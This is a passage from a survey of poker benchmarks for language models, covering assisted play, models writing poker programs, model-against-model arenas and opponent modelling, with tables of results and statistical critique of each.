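| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 | 75 ± 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 | 124 ± 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 | 83 ± 137 |
| PokerSkill's rules, no model | | −132 ± 19 | |

Li and colleagues label their margins as standard errors in the main results table but as 95% intervals in the appendix. The default score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Provost and colleagues, who confirm in their appendix that its margin of 44 is a standard error. If the other margins are also standard errors, the improvement is clear for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Claude Opus 4.7. If Li and colleagues' own margins are 95% intervals, Claude Opus 4.7's improvement is 83 ± 70, which just excludes zero.

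The bottom row shows the only test of PokerSkill's parts. Li and colleagues removed the language model and had the code always take the first option on its list. This program lost 132 mbb/hand, the same as GPT-5.5 on its own. Adding GPT-5.5 to the rules improved the result by 75 ± 56 mbb/hand. The improvements from adding Claude Opus 4.6 (52 ± 68) and Claude Opus 4.7 (45 ± 131) could be due to luck, so GPT-5.5 is the only one of the three models with clear evidence of improving on the rules alone.

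Always taking the first option is also crude. On the river with 5♣ 4♣, the large bluff came first, so the program would have bluffed with that hand every time. A simple program that chose at random in sensible proportions might have done better, leaving GPT-5.5 less room to improve on it.

### Knowledge or application?

Li and colleagues interpret the results as support for their view that the models have the knowledge but need help applying it. The improvement is also consistent with the models lacking the knowledge, because PokerSkill supplies much of it. Its tables of frequencies and budgets contain precise numbers that a model may never have learned. The code also identifies the model's hand, which prevents some of the card-reading errors that Provost and colleagues found, and removes many bad actions before the model can choose them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate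 the effect of the expert rules from that of the model's judgement.

A version that supplied only the labels would show how much the models gain from reading the situation correctly. In another version, each model could write its own library of advice, which the code would retrieve in the same way. If that worked as well as the experts' library, it would be strong evidence that the models already had the knowledge.

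Wang and colleagues' tests give some support to Li and colleagues' view. Models benefited from a rule chosen for the particular hand but not from raw solver figures, so extra information helped only when the relevant part had been selected for them.

Li and colleagues also suggest that longer reasoning may make the problem worse, since it gives a model more factors to weigh. They point out that some newer models did worse than older ones with the default prompt. The evidence that longer reasoning hurts is weak, because luck could explain why GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.4 did far better with reasoning than without it.

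### "Without training or solvers"

PokerSkill's title claims expert-level play without training or solvers. The program consults no solver during a hand, and nobody trained the models specially for it. But the players who wrote its library had spent years studying game theory, and Li and colleagues describe its contents as informed by "solver study", so the library contains, in words and numbers, some of what solvers had already worked out. The paper does not directly test the claim of expert-level play, because it includes no results for human professionals against GTO Wizard AI.

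Li and colleagues also report that all three assisted models outperform Slumbot, which lost 194 ± 41 mbb/hand to GTO Wizard AI. The models never played Slumbot, so the comparison relies on how each did against GTO Wizard AI. That opponent may have changed since Slumbot's match, and it could exploit Slumbot's limited set of bet sizes in ways that a language model might not.

By the same comparison, PokerSkill's rules outperform Slumbot even without a model. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' statement that the rules alone are not a strong strategy. Either the rules are stronger than Li and colleagues suggest, or losses to GTO Wizard AI don't reliably predict how a player would do against Slumbot. A direct match would help to settle this, but Slumbot doesn't offer AIVAT. Li and colleagues estimate that without it, a match of similar precision would take about 150,000 hands and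 cost between $10,500 and $45,000 per model.

The rules may also make the assisted models easier to exploit. Li, Wang and Huang have released the code, so an opponent could look up which actions the rules allow in each situation. For example, an opponent who knew that PokerSkill always checked a certain kind of draw on a paired turn could rule out those hands whenever it bet. The scores against GTO Wizard AI would not reveal this weakness.

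### What an assisted score measures

An assisted score measures the model and its help together. A tester can isolate the model's contribution by comparing its score with that of the simplest program given the same help. For ToolPoker, that program would copy the solver's answer, and the model can at best match the program's score against an equilibrium opponent. The ToolPoker score therefore mainly shows how reliably the model describes a hand and follows instructions. PokerSkill leaves more room for judgement, and GPT-5.5's lead over a program that always picks the first option is reasonable evidence that the model chooses well among sensible actions.

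PokerSkill's remaining errors come from both the model and the code. The model sometimes chooses a poor bet size when the code has correctly allowed a bet. Other times, the code puts a borderline hand in the wrong class, or its budgets allow bets on the flop and turn that leave the hand unable to call a raise on the river. A model with better judgement would avoid the bet-sizing errors, but it would still repeat many of the others if it obeyed the rules.

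Neither form of help accounts for how a particular opponent plays. ToolPoker's solver returns an equilibrium action regardless of the opponent, and Li and colleagues deliberately wrote general principles instead of ways to beat specific opponents. To exploit an opponent who folds too often, a model would have to depart from the solver's answer, which ToolPoker's training penalises.

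## Husky Hold'em Bench: models that write the playing program

Experienced players wrote PokerSkill's rules, which could play poker even without a model. In another kind of test, the model writes a program that then plays without it. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, does this for six-player no-limit hold'em.

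Each model writes a poker program in Python and improves it over five rounds, using feedback on its performance. According to *huskyholdem bench*, the project's guide to its software, every program must keep a fixed set of functions, which the game calls at set points, such as when the program has to act. The model can write what it likes inside these functions and add to them. Each program runs in its own sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. Six programs then play 1,000 hands, and each one's score is the money it wins or loses.

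Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most successful programs. Kumar and colleagues found that the top models' programs tended to play a balanced or aggressive game, while lower-ranked models' programs played more defensively. This doesn't show that the top programs were close to equilibrium, since an aggressive program profits just by betting if several others at the table fold too often. The same program might do badly against opponents who call.

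The results are averages over several trials, because 1,000 hands are too few to average out luck. If results varied as much per hand as in Burch and colleagues' two-player simulations, the 95% margin of error over 1,000 hands would be about 80 bb/100. Playing more hands would shrink that margin without requiring further answers from the model, since the program is already written. But a model may also write a good program on one attempt and a poor one on the next, and more hands would not average out that variation.

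### The same engine, a different ranking

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) uses the Husky poker engine for one of six games in which models' programs compete. Each tournament has two models and lasts 15 rounds. Before each round, each model has up to 30 steps to edit its program, and after the round it receives records of the games. It keeps nothing else from earlier rounds except what it saved in its own files.

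Eight models took part, and each pair played ten poker tournaments. GPT-5 had the highest poker rating, 1599, followed by GPT-5 mini with 1429 and o3 with 1277. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best over the six games but came fourth in poker. Husky's winner, listed here as Claude Sonnet 4, came fifth with 1233. The 366-point gap means GPT-5 should win about 89% of its tournaments against Claude Sonnet 4. The two tests differ in the number of players, the opponents and the chances to revise, so neither shows conclusively which model wrote the best poker programs. Both rankings cover 2025 models, which newer ones have since overtaken.

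The repeated rounds also show how well models adapt. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 review the revisions in all six games, and checked its judgements against human ones in 100 cases. Every model except the two Claude models made changes unsupported by its own analysis or tests in more than 65% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about a fifth.

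Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all its rounds but fewer than a third of those that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to reconsider a losing strategy. Part of the drop would occur anyway, because a model is more likely to lose to a strong opponent, and it faces the same opponent in the next round.

In a further experiment, three models played Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other in a shared memory. The models could read their opponent's program from the previous round, which gave them an ideal opportunity to exploit it because the code contains the opponent's whole strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at the code in 99% of rounds but won slightly fewer rounds than it had without access, so reading an opponent's strategy evidently did not guarantee finding a good reply to it. GPT-5 looked in only 13% of rounds and won 75% of all its rounds,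 about eight percentage points more than without access.

### How a model can write a better player than it is

Writing a program avoids several weaknesses models have when they play directly. Correct code never misclassifies an offsuit hand as suited. A program can bluff one time in three by comparing a random number with 1/3, whereas most of the models Foster tested could not mix their actions reliably by themselves. A model that knows the steps of CFR can also write them as code for the computer to repeat.

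In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 nano each write the rules of Connect Four as a program, and a standard Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) used those rules to choose moves. This method beat the same models playing directly by 29 games to 1 and 30 games to 0. *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, which introduced the approach, identifies illegal moves and shallow planning as the main faults of direct play.

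However, Aguilar Martín supplied the search, so the result shows how much a model gains from search when it can describe a game correctly. In Husky Hold'em Bench, the model must also choose the algorithm and make it work.

A program can also repeat the same mistake in every game. Aguilar Martín tested this with a chess-like game on a 5 × 5 board, adding a rule that the player with more pieces wins if the players reach a combined 100 moves. The rule decides about half of games between competent players but only 2.5% of games played at random. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 20 programs from instructions that left out the rule, and each program had to reproduce a sample of about 40 random games without error.

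If a rule affects a random game with probability *r*, the chance that it affects none of *N* games is (1 − *r*)^*N*. With *r* at 2.5% and 40 games, that is about 36%. Nine of the 20 programs passed. MCTS scored 34.5% when it used them against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with about 50% when both sides had the correct rules. Testing 200 random games would miss the rule less than 1% of the time, but a few games between competent players would be a more efficient check.

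These tests therefore measure programming skill, knowledge of algorithms, and whether the model understands the game well enough to choose a suitable method. They do not measure judgement during play, because the model never sees a hand while its program is playing. The program can adjust to an opponent only in ways the model prepared in advance. A program based on sound poker ideas may also score poorly because of a bug. Programs written by models can also serve as test opponents, as in GENSTRAT.

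### Grouping hands for a solver

A model can also contribute one part of a program and leave the rest to established methods. In *Abstraction Agent* (2026), Li and Huang, who also worked on PokerSkill, use a model to group hands for a solver, which must then use the same strategy for every hand in a group.

Kuhn poker is too small to need grouping, but it shows how grouping cards can weaken play. Suppose player two treats the jack and the queen as a single "low" card and must bet and call equally often with both. Player two then does best by betting a low card one time in three after a check and calling a bet with it one time in three. This means sometimes calling with a jack, which cannot win. Player one therefore wins an average of 4/3 of a chip with a king instead of 7/6, and does no better than before with a jack or queen. Player one's overall average rises from −1/18 to zero, so the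 grouping costs player two 1/18 of a chip per hand.

In hold'em, the standard method groups hands by expected hand strength, the average chance of beating a random hand over all the public cards still to come. This average can hide important differences between hands. With one card to come, a modest pair and a flush draw may have similar averages, but the pair will probably stay modest while the draw will become either very strong or nearly worthless.

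The Abstraction Agent looks for several relevant qualities:

1. GPT-5.5 reads a description of the game and proposes features, such as how easily better hands could overtake this one. It also describes what scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 would mean for each feature.
2. It scores every possible hand on these features, 20 to 30 hands at a time.
3. Ordinary code removes features that hardly vary or that duplicate others.
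4. A clustering algorithm puts hands with similar scores into the same group.

Li and Huang tested the groups on two turn positions from Libratus's published material. They solved the grouped game with CFR, then calculated the strategy's exploitability in the ungrouped game. The table gives exploitability as a percentage of the pot, and the agent's results are averages over ten runs.

| Number of groups | Paired board, agent | Paired board, hand strength | Ace-high board, agent | Ace-high board, hand strength |
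|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.37% | 3.35% | 13.59% | 10.88% |
| 50 | 1.42% | 1.92% | 4.83% | 5.92% |
| 100 | 0.36% | 0.98% | 1.02% | 2.56% |

With 100 groups, the agent's exploitability was about 62% lower than the standard method's. With 20 groups, the agent's was higher, apparently because step 3 sometimes left too few features to beat a simple ranking by strength. An existing method that also accounts for how much a hand's strength could change did better than both. With 50 groups, its exploitability was 0.53% on the paired board and 2.54% on the ace-high board. But that method needs software to evaluate hands, while the agent needs only a description of the game and the position.

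The results depended heavily on the model. With 100 groups, Llama 3.3 70B did somewhat worse than the standard method, and Qwen2.5-32B's groups were two to four times as exploitable. The pipeline could therefore test a model's strategic knowledge separately from its ability to play a hand.

GPT-5.5 might have remembered useful features from poker books, so Li and Huang invented a game called ROVER Trials. Each player bets on a hidden vehicle that has a power rating, a grip rating and one terrain speciality. After the first round of betting, the game reveals one of five terrains. A vehicle travels a distance equal to its power, plus its grip if the ground is rough, plus 10 if the terrain is its speciality.

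Given only the rules, GPT-5.5 produced groups that were 8% less exploitable than the standard method's when there were five groups, and 34% less exploitable when there were 30. The standard method is a weak baseline because it ranks vehicles by expected distance. For example, two vehicles with power 2 and grip 2, one specialised in sand and the other in mud, both average 5.2 over the five terrains, although the first travels 12 on sand and the second 14 on mud. The 125 possible vehicles have only 25 different averages, so the method cannot separate such specialists, however many groups it uses. GPT-5.5 had no clear advantage over a method that also considers variation in distance. The experiment is still good evidence that GPT-5.5 can identify what matters in an unfamiliar game.

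### A search program for more than 400 games

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) pursues the more ambitious goal of finding a single search method that plays many games well. The Google DeepMind project builds on AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly edits programs and automatic tests determine which versions to develop further.

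Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote two kinds of code. One was a general search method, which had to work unchanged in every game. The other contained knowledge of a particular game, such as which moves look promising, what a position is worth, and which hidden cards are possible. A good search method might look bad when combined with poor knowledge, so the researchers compared each new method with a standard method, PUCT, that had the same knowledge. They divided the improvement by the greatest improvement possible. For example, if PUCT averaged 0.2 in a game with a maximum of 1 and the new method averaged 0.6, the new method's score was 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Once the programs reliably beat their current opponent in a game, the best of them became the next opponent.

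Li, Schultz and colleagues carried out five separate runs and compared the resulting search methods with 15 established versions of MCTS, including PUCT. Each program had 50 milliseconds per move. The table gives the share of games in which the new methods ranked higher.

| Set of games | Number of games | Ranked above PUCT | Ranked above the closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used during development | 50 | 65% | 59% |
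| Existing games held back for testing | 19 | 62% | 52% |
| Newly generated games | 360 | 70% | 57% |
| Games with knowledge from neural networks | 17 | 53% | 53% |

The result for the 360 new games is the most convincing, because the programs could not have been tuned to them during development. In the second and fourth sets, the lead over the closest rival is within the margin of error. The scores also reflect the whole process of writing, testing and selection, so they don't show what Gemini would produce in a single attempt.

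Specialised programs built for one game remained much stronger, winning nearly every game at their middle and highest settings. Against their lowest settings, the new programs scored 32% to 41% in Othello but at most 10% in 9 × 9 go and 7% in chess. Li, Schultz and colleagues conclude that better search cannot make up for missing knowledge of a game.

In Leduc hold'em, the new search methods with 100 simulations per move were less exploitable than PUCT with 1,000. Adding Gemini's knowledge of promising moves and position values reduced exploitability to 0.91. But when the program also used Gemini's code for guessing the opponent's cards from their actions, exploitability rose to 1.21, because an opponent could mislead it by betting deceptively. With the usual ante of one chip, a player who folds to every bet has an exploitability of 1, so even the better version was only slightly harder to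 exploit, although its exploitability was not used to select it. CFR comes far closer to equilibrium in a game this small, so choosing it would have helped more than refining the search.

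## Game Arena poker: models against each other

A match against GTO Wizard AI cannot show how well a model exploits weak play, but matches between language models might, because all of them have weaknesses. In February 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, added heads-up no-limit hold'em to their Game Arena platform. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition and a livestreamed knockout tournament. The ranking comes from a much larger contest in which ten models all played each other. Each of the 45 pairings played 20,000 hands, so every model played about 180,000 hands. The *Game Arena* paper followed in September.

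### A hundred hands with every card shown

Both players start each hand with 100 big blinds. Each pairing plays separate episodes of 100 hands. During an episode, a model sees a full text record of the earlier hands, and the record resets when the next episode begins.

After each hand, both players also see each other's private cards, even if one of them folded. This makes an opponent's habits much easier to learn than in ordinary poker, but leaves the players less to infer.

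A hundred hands still provide little evidence about rarer situations. If a third of an opponent's river bets are bluffs, ten of those bets will usually include between one and six bluffs. Pre-flop habits show up sooner, because each player has 50 hands in each seat.

Professional players helped write the prompt. It tells the model to maximise its expected value, to play the equilibrium strategy by default, and to deviate only to exploit the opponent's tendencies. Without a stated aim, a model might reasonably play to protect its chips or to entertain. The model must also explain its reasoning in poker terms, such as pot odds, before it acts. The harness does not list the legal actions. A model that chooses an illegal action gets a second try. If that is also illegal, the harness enters a check for the model, or a fold if there is a bet to call.

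### Mirrored deals

Game Arena cannot use AIVAT, so it reduces luck with mirrored deals, playing each 100-hand sequence of cards twice, with the seats swapped the second time. *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* (Littman and Zinkevich) describes the same method, using pairs of 1,000-hand matches. The organisers reset the programs after each match so that the programs could not remember the cards.

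One of Game Arena's published hands shows how mirroring works. The blinds were 1 and 2 chips. GPT-5 mini had T♣ T♥ and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had Q♣ 4♣. GPT-5 mini raised to 6 before the flop and bet 4 on a flop of Q♠ 7♦ 6♠, and Claude called both times. Both players checked the A♦ on the turn. The 4♠ on the river gave Claude two pair. Claude bet 10, GPT-5 mini called, and Claude won 20 chips.

In the mirrored hand, Claude has the tens and GPT-5 mini has the queen and four. If the betting is the same until the river and Claude then folds to the bet of 10, it loses only the 10 chips it has already put in. Claude is then 10 chips ahead over the two hands, because it folded the tens on the river and GPT-5 mini called with them. If both models had played the cards identically, the total would have been zero.

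Luck still affects the outcome. Claude's fold saves chips because GPT-5 mini has two pair, but the same fold would be a mistake against an opponent who bluffed often enough. The two hands also come from separate episodes, so the models may have assessed each other's play differently in each.

### The results

The table gives each model's average result over its nine pairings, followed by some statistics on its play before the flop. "Hands entered" is the share of hands in which the model chose to put in chips beyond the forced bets. The last two columns show how it responded from the big blind when the small blind raised; in the remaining cases, it called.

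| Model | Result (bb/100) | 95% interval | Hands entered | Folded to a raise | Re-raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 | 96% | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 | 89% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 | 92% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 | 83% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 | 87% | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 0 to 12 | 69% | 34% | 16% |
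| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 | 79% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −19 to −11 | 55% | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | −27 to −10 | 81% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 | 90% | 21% | 18% |

GPT-5.2's first place and GPT-5 mini's last place are clear. Grok 4's third place is less certain, because its interval overlaps with those of both Claude models. It also has the widest interval of the ten, which suggests its results varied most between episodes.

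In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), GPT-5 mini won more than 2 big blinds per hand (over 200 bb/100) across 100 hands against Slumbot. With the standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand that Burch and colleagues found, the 95% margin of error for 100 hands is about 255 bb/100, so 100 hands are too few to rule out a heavy long-run loss.

Google runs Game Arena and enters its own models, although Kelly describes the platform as "independent". The poker results give no sign of favouritism, since Gemini 3 Flash came sixth and Gemini 3 Pro eighth. Google has released the software and the complete game records, so outsiders can check the results. But Google chooses the games, and its models do much better in the other two, chess and Werewolf.

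The paper's poker table covers models available in February 2026, so Plomecka and colleagues' ratings are a better guide to newer ones.

### Loose and tight play

Most of the models played loosely, entering a large share of hands. This is normal in heads-up poker, where a player who waits for good cards keeps losing the blinds. Gemini 3 Pro was the tightest player. It raised only 53% of its hands from the small blind and folded 44% of the time when the small blind raised, which probably explains much of its loss.

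But playing many hands did not guarantee a profit. GPT-5 mini raised 98% of its hands from the small blind, compared with 92% for GPT-5.2, but finished 141 bb/100 behind GPT-5.2. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast were also loose, yet one won and the other lost. *Game Arena* attributes much of the difference between such models to their play after the flop but gives no statistics for those rounds.

The models also defended the big blind differently. Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time and called 31%, while Claude Opus 4.5 re-raised 12% and called 65%. Both made money overall. These percentages don't measure bluffing, because they don't show which hands a model re-raised. The charts of individual starting hands show that Grok 4 re-raised its worst hands more often than the Claude models re-raised almost any hand, so many of its re-raises were bluffs.

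### What a pool score means

A model's score is the average of its results against the other nine models. Since one player wins what the other loses, the ten scores add up to zero, apart from rounding. The four losing models have a combined score of −139.3, and GPT-5 mini accounts for 94.9 of that, or 68%.

GPT-5 mini lost an average of 94.9 bb/100 to its nine opponents. Playing it added an average of 10.5 bb/100 (94.9/9) to each opponent's overall score, which is more than Gemini 3 Flash's entire profit. If Gemini 3 Flash won the average amount from GPT-5 mini, it lost an average of 5.7 bb/100 to the other eight models. If it broke even with GPT-5 mini, it won an average of 6.2 bb/100 from the others.

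*Game Arena* reports the share of matches won in each pairing, but not the chips won. GPT-5.2 won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided pairing, but it won more than half its matches in only three of its nine pairings. The paper concludes that large margins against a few opponents produced Grok 4's high score.

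That is probably right, although a losing record in matches doesn't always mean a loss of chips. A player who wins 100 big blinds in each of four matches and loses 10 in each of six is still 340 big blinds ahead. An aggressive player could easily have results like these.

Grok 4's nine pairing results add up to 244 bb/100 (9 × 27.1). If it won all of that from GPT-5 mini, it broke even on average against the other eight models. As a less extreme example, suppose Grok 4 won 200 bb/100 from GPT-5 mini and o3 won 100. The table shows how their scores would change with different opponents.

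| Opponents | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The nine actual opponents | +29.7 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini left out | +20.9 | +5.5 |
| A second model added that plays exactly like GPT-5 mini | +36.7 | +44.4 |

On these assumptions, adding one weak model would move Grok 4 ahead of o3, even though neither had changed how it played.

Computer poker competitions ran into this problem long ago and often used two scoring rules. One ranked programs by total winnings against the whole field. The other was an instant run-off that eliminated the program with the lowest total in each round (Carnegie Mellon University). *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* (Waugh, 2017) reports that PokerBot5 came second on total winnings, with 32.7 bb/100, but only fifth in the run-off. It lost an average of 20.9 bb/100 against the four programs that finished above it in the run-off.

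In the 2012 no-limit contest, the University of Alberta's program Hyperborean did not lose to any opponent but came second on total winnings. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, written by a member of the Alberta team, the winner took many chips from some weaker entries, which Hyperborean was not designed to exploit.

Head-to-head results don't always give a consistent ranking either. In one of the 2006 tournaments that Littman and Zinkevich describe, Teddy beat BluffBot, BluffBot beat Monash BPP, and Monash BPP beat Teddy by the largest margin of the three. No single rating could predict all three results.

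Ranking by total winnings favours models that exploit weak opponents, while a run-off gives more weight to results against strong ones. GPT-5.2 had a winning record against every opponent, so its first place depends less on which rule is used. Grok 4 might rank much lower in a run-off, which can be checked using the released hand records.

### Grok 4 against two kinds of opponent

Three of the ten models also appear in the GTO Wizard Benchmark. The table shows their luck-adjusted results from that benchmark, with 95% margins of error, beside their Game Arena scores.

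| Model | Against GTO Wizard AI (bb/100) | In Game Arena (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 ± 10.1 | +17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 ± 7.5 | −15.2 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 ± 15.1 | +27.1 |

Grok 4 did worst of the three against the near-equilibrium program and best against the other language models. The simplest explanation is the difference in opponents. If a player raises to 3 big blinds and Grok 4 re-raises to 9, it risks 8 more to win the 4 already in the pot. The re-raise makes an immediate profit with any two cards if the opponent folds more than two thirds of the time. A near-equilibrium player doesn't fold that often, because its opponent could then profit by re-raising with any hand. Some language models might fold that often, but the paper does not report their responses to re-raises.

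Other differences between the tests may have contributed:

- **Stacks.** Players start with 200 big blinds in the GTO Wizard Benchmark and 100 in Game Arena. Re-raising with weak hands builds large pots, and deeper stacks leave more to lose in them.
- **History.** A model that adapts well would benefit from Game Arena's record of earlier hands, which Provost and colleagues did not provide.
- **Prompts.** In one test, the prompt identifies the opponent as a near-equilibrium solver and asks for one or two sentences of reasoning. In the other, it invites the model to exploit its opponent and asks for a fuller explanation.
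- **Settings.** Grok 4 played GTO Wizard AI with high reasoning. The Game Arena models used their providers' default settings.

Researchers could separate these causes by having Grok 4 play against a near-equilibrium program under Game Arena's conditions, with the same stacks, prompt and history. If Grok 4 still lost heavily, the difference in opponents would explain most of the contrast.

### Adaptation or a fixed style

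*Game Arena* says that Grok 4's re-raising worked mainly by exploiting weaker opponents, but Grok 4 may not have adapted to them. A model that re-raises constantly will beat anyone who folds too much, even if it plays the same way against everyone. The reported figures are averages over all nine opponents, so they don't show whether Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time against each of them, or much more often against players who folded and less against those who did not, which would suggest adaptation.

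One check for adaptation would compare the start and end of each episode, since a model has no information about its opponent in the first hand and has 99 earlier hands to draw on by the last. Winnings are a poor measure of adaptation. Comparing the first 20 hands with the last 20 gives 4,000 hands of each per pairing. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the difference has a 95% margin of error of about 57 bb/100, or 19 bb/100 if all nine pairings are combined. Mirrored deals would reduce this margin somewhat. Winnings would also fail to show adaptation if both players adapted equally well, because neither would win more than before.

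Changes in behaviour are much easier to detect. If the opponent raises 80% of the time from the small blind, each set of 4,000 hands contains about 1,600 decisions on how to defend the big blind. That is enough to detect a change of about 3.5 percentage points in how often a model re-raises. If the model re-raised more as the episode went on against opponents that folded too much, and less against opponents that did not, it would be responding to them. The paper does not make this comparison, although the released records would allow it.

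A more direct experiment would have the same model play with and without the history, or with the history of a different opponent. If its results stayed the same, the model would not be making good use of the history. Game Arena did not run this control, but *Poker Arena*, another hold'em test, does vary the models' memory.

Testers could also use programs with known faults as opponents, so that they can calculate the best response. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) does this with a specialised poker program that reads the record of earlier hands. The program plays Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em against both deliberately flawed and equilibrium strategies.

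Such a test works best with opponents with opposite faults. In Kuhn poker, one opponent might never call a bet with the queen and another might always call with it. A model that bluffs with every jack profits from the first opponent but loses 2 chips on every bluff against the second. To do well against both, a model has to find out which one it is facing.

### PokerBattle and the Vals benchmark

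The developer Max Pavlov built PokerBattle, one of two smaller events in 2025 that seated more models at a table. It ran for five days in October with nine models. Each had $100,000 in play money and played 3,799 hands with blinds of $10 and $20. OpenAI's o3 won with a profit of $36,691, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 second and Grok 4 third, and reports that many models struggled with bluffing and pot odds.

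SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* gives the profits of the second and third models as $33,641 and $28,796. The top three won about 48, 44 and 38 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). If results varied as much per hand as in Burch and colleagues' simulations, each figure has a 95% margin of error of about 41 bb/100, so the order of the three could easily be due to luck. The results also depended heavily on one weak player, Llama 4, which lost its entire $100,000, slightly more than the top three won combined.

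Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) tested 17 models over 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. Players start each 100-hand game with 100 big blinds and carry their chips from hand to hand. A player who runs out of chips is out until the next game. A rating system called TrueSkill estimates each model's skill from the players' finishing order. The margin of a win doesn't affect the rating, so it rewards steady survival more than Game Arena's score does.

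GPT-5.2 came first here too, with a rating of 1132. Gemini 3 Flash finished third with a tight, cautious style that had earned it little in Game Arena. The number of players probably explains part of the difference, because a player waiting for good cards loses much less at a larger table. At a full ten-player table, each player posts the two blinds once every ten hands, so folding every hand loses 15 bb/100, compared with 75 in a two-player game.

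Vals AI also compares how different models played the same pair of aces, with results ranging from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467. It credits the most profitable play with "excellent value extraction", but the model that made it had miscounted its chips. The model started the hand with 209 chips and had 89 left after calling a re-raise to 120, but it calculated that it had 149 and tried to bet 150 on the flop.

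## Poker Arena: reading opponents, bluffing and memory

Game Arena gave each model a record of earlier hands but did not test whether the models learned from it. Several smaller projects study this more directly, either by scoring what models write about their opponents or by changing what the models can remember. Conventional poker programs have modelled opponents for much longer, and their methods show how much evidence is needed to judge an opponent reliably.

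### Inferring a strategy from bets

*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2005) treats the opponent's strategy as an unknown to estimate. The program starts with a set of possible strategies and a probability for each. After every hand, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each probability by the chance that the strategy would have produced the observed actions, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

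As an example, suppose player one in Kuhn poker holds the queen and checks. Player two is equally likely to be a balanced player, who bets every king and a third of their jacks, or a wild player, who bets every king and every jack. Player two bets. They must hold the king or the jack, with equal probability, so:

- A balanced player would bet with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 2/3.
- A wild player would always bet.
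- The probability that player two is wild therefore rises from 1/2 to 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5.

Half of a wild player's bets are bluffs, compared with a quarter of a balanced player's, so the chance that this bet is a bluff is 3/5 × 1/2 + 2/5 × 1/4, or 40%. Calling wins 2 chips 40% of the time and loses 2 the other 60%, an average loss of 0.4 chips. Folding loses 1 chip, so player one should call.

If player one calls and sees a jack, the probability that the opponent is wild rises to 3/4. If player one sees a king, it returns to 1/2, because both types bet every king. If player one folds, the card stays hidden and the estimate remains 3/5, which is still above the initial 1/2. A folded hand therefore provides evidence too, and Southey and colleagues include it by adding up the probabilities for every hand the opponent could have held.

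The test ran for 200 hands of Leduc hold'em, with 1,000 possible strategies drawn at random. The method won more than an equilibrium strategy did against opponents drawn in the same way, which is the most favourable test for it. Within 20 hands, the method usually assigned nearly all the probability to one strategy. It did this even against an equilibrium player, whose strategy was almost certainly not among the 1,000, so it assigned high probability to a wrong model.

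An older program that only counted actions could wrongly estimate that its opponent always had a winning hand. It would then keep folding, so the opponent never had to show the cards that would correct the mistake. Both programs assumed that the opponent's strategy stayed the same.

### Limiting the risk

A best response to a wrong model of the opponent can lose heavily. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) explains the restricted Nash response, which limits this risk by assuming that the opponent follows the model only with probability *p*. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it as the equilibrium of a game made of two copies of the original. The opponent must follow the model in one copy and can play anything in the other, and the player does not know which copy they are in. Setting *p* to 0 gives equilibrium play, and setting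 it to 1 gives a full best response.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. For any *p* between 2/3 and 8/9, the restricted response is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. It gains 1/6 of a point per round and can lose at most 1/3. Playing paper in a third of rounds and an even mix of all three gestures in the rest has the same maximum loss but gains only 1/12. The restricted response does better because its rock beats scissors, the counter to paper, so it can play paper more often without raising the maximum loss.

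Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, compute such responses during play in larger games, and their method outperformed earlier ones against Slumbot. In July 2026, Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, added a safety check before each change of strategy:

1. Count the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations.
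2. Treat a frequency as a fault only when its whole margin of error lies well away from the equilibrium frequency.
3. Build a model of the opponent that uses the smallest fault consistent with the evidence.
4. Compute restricted responses to this model for several values of *p*.
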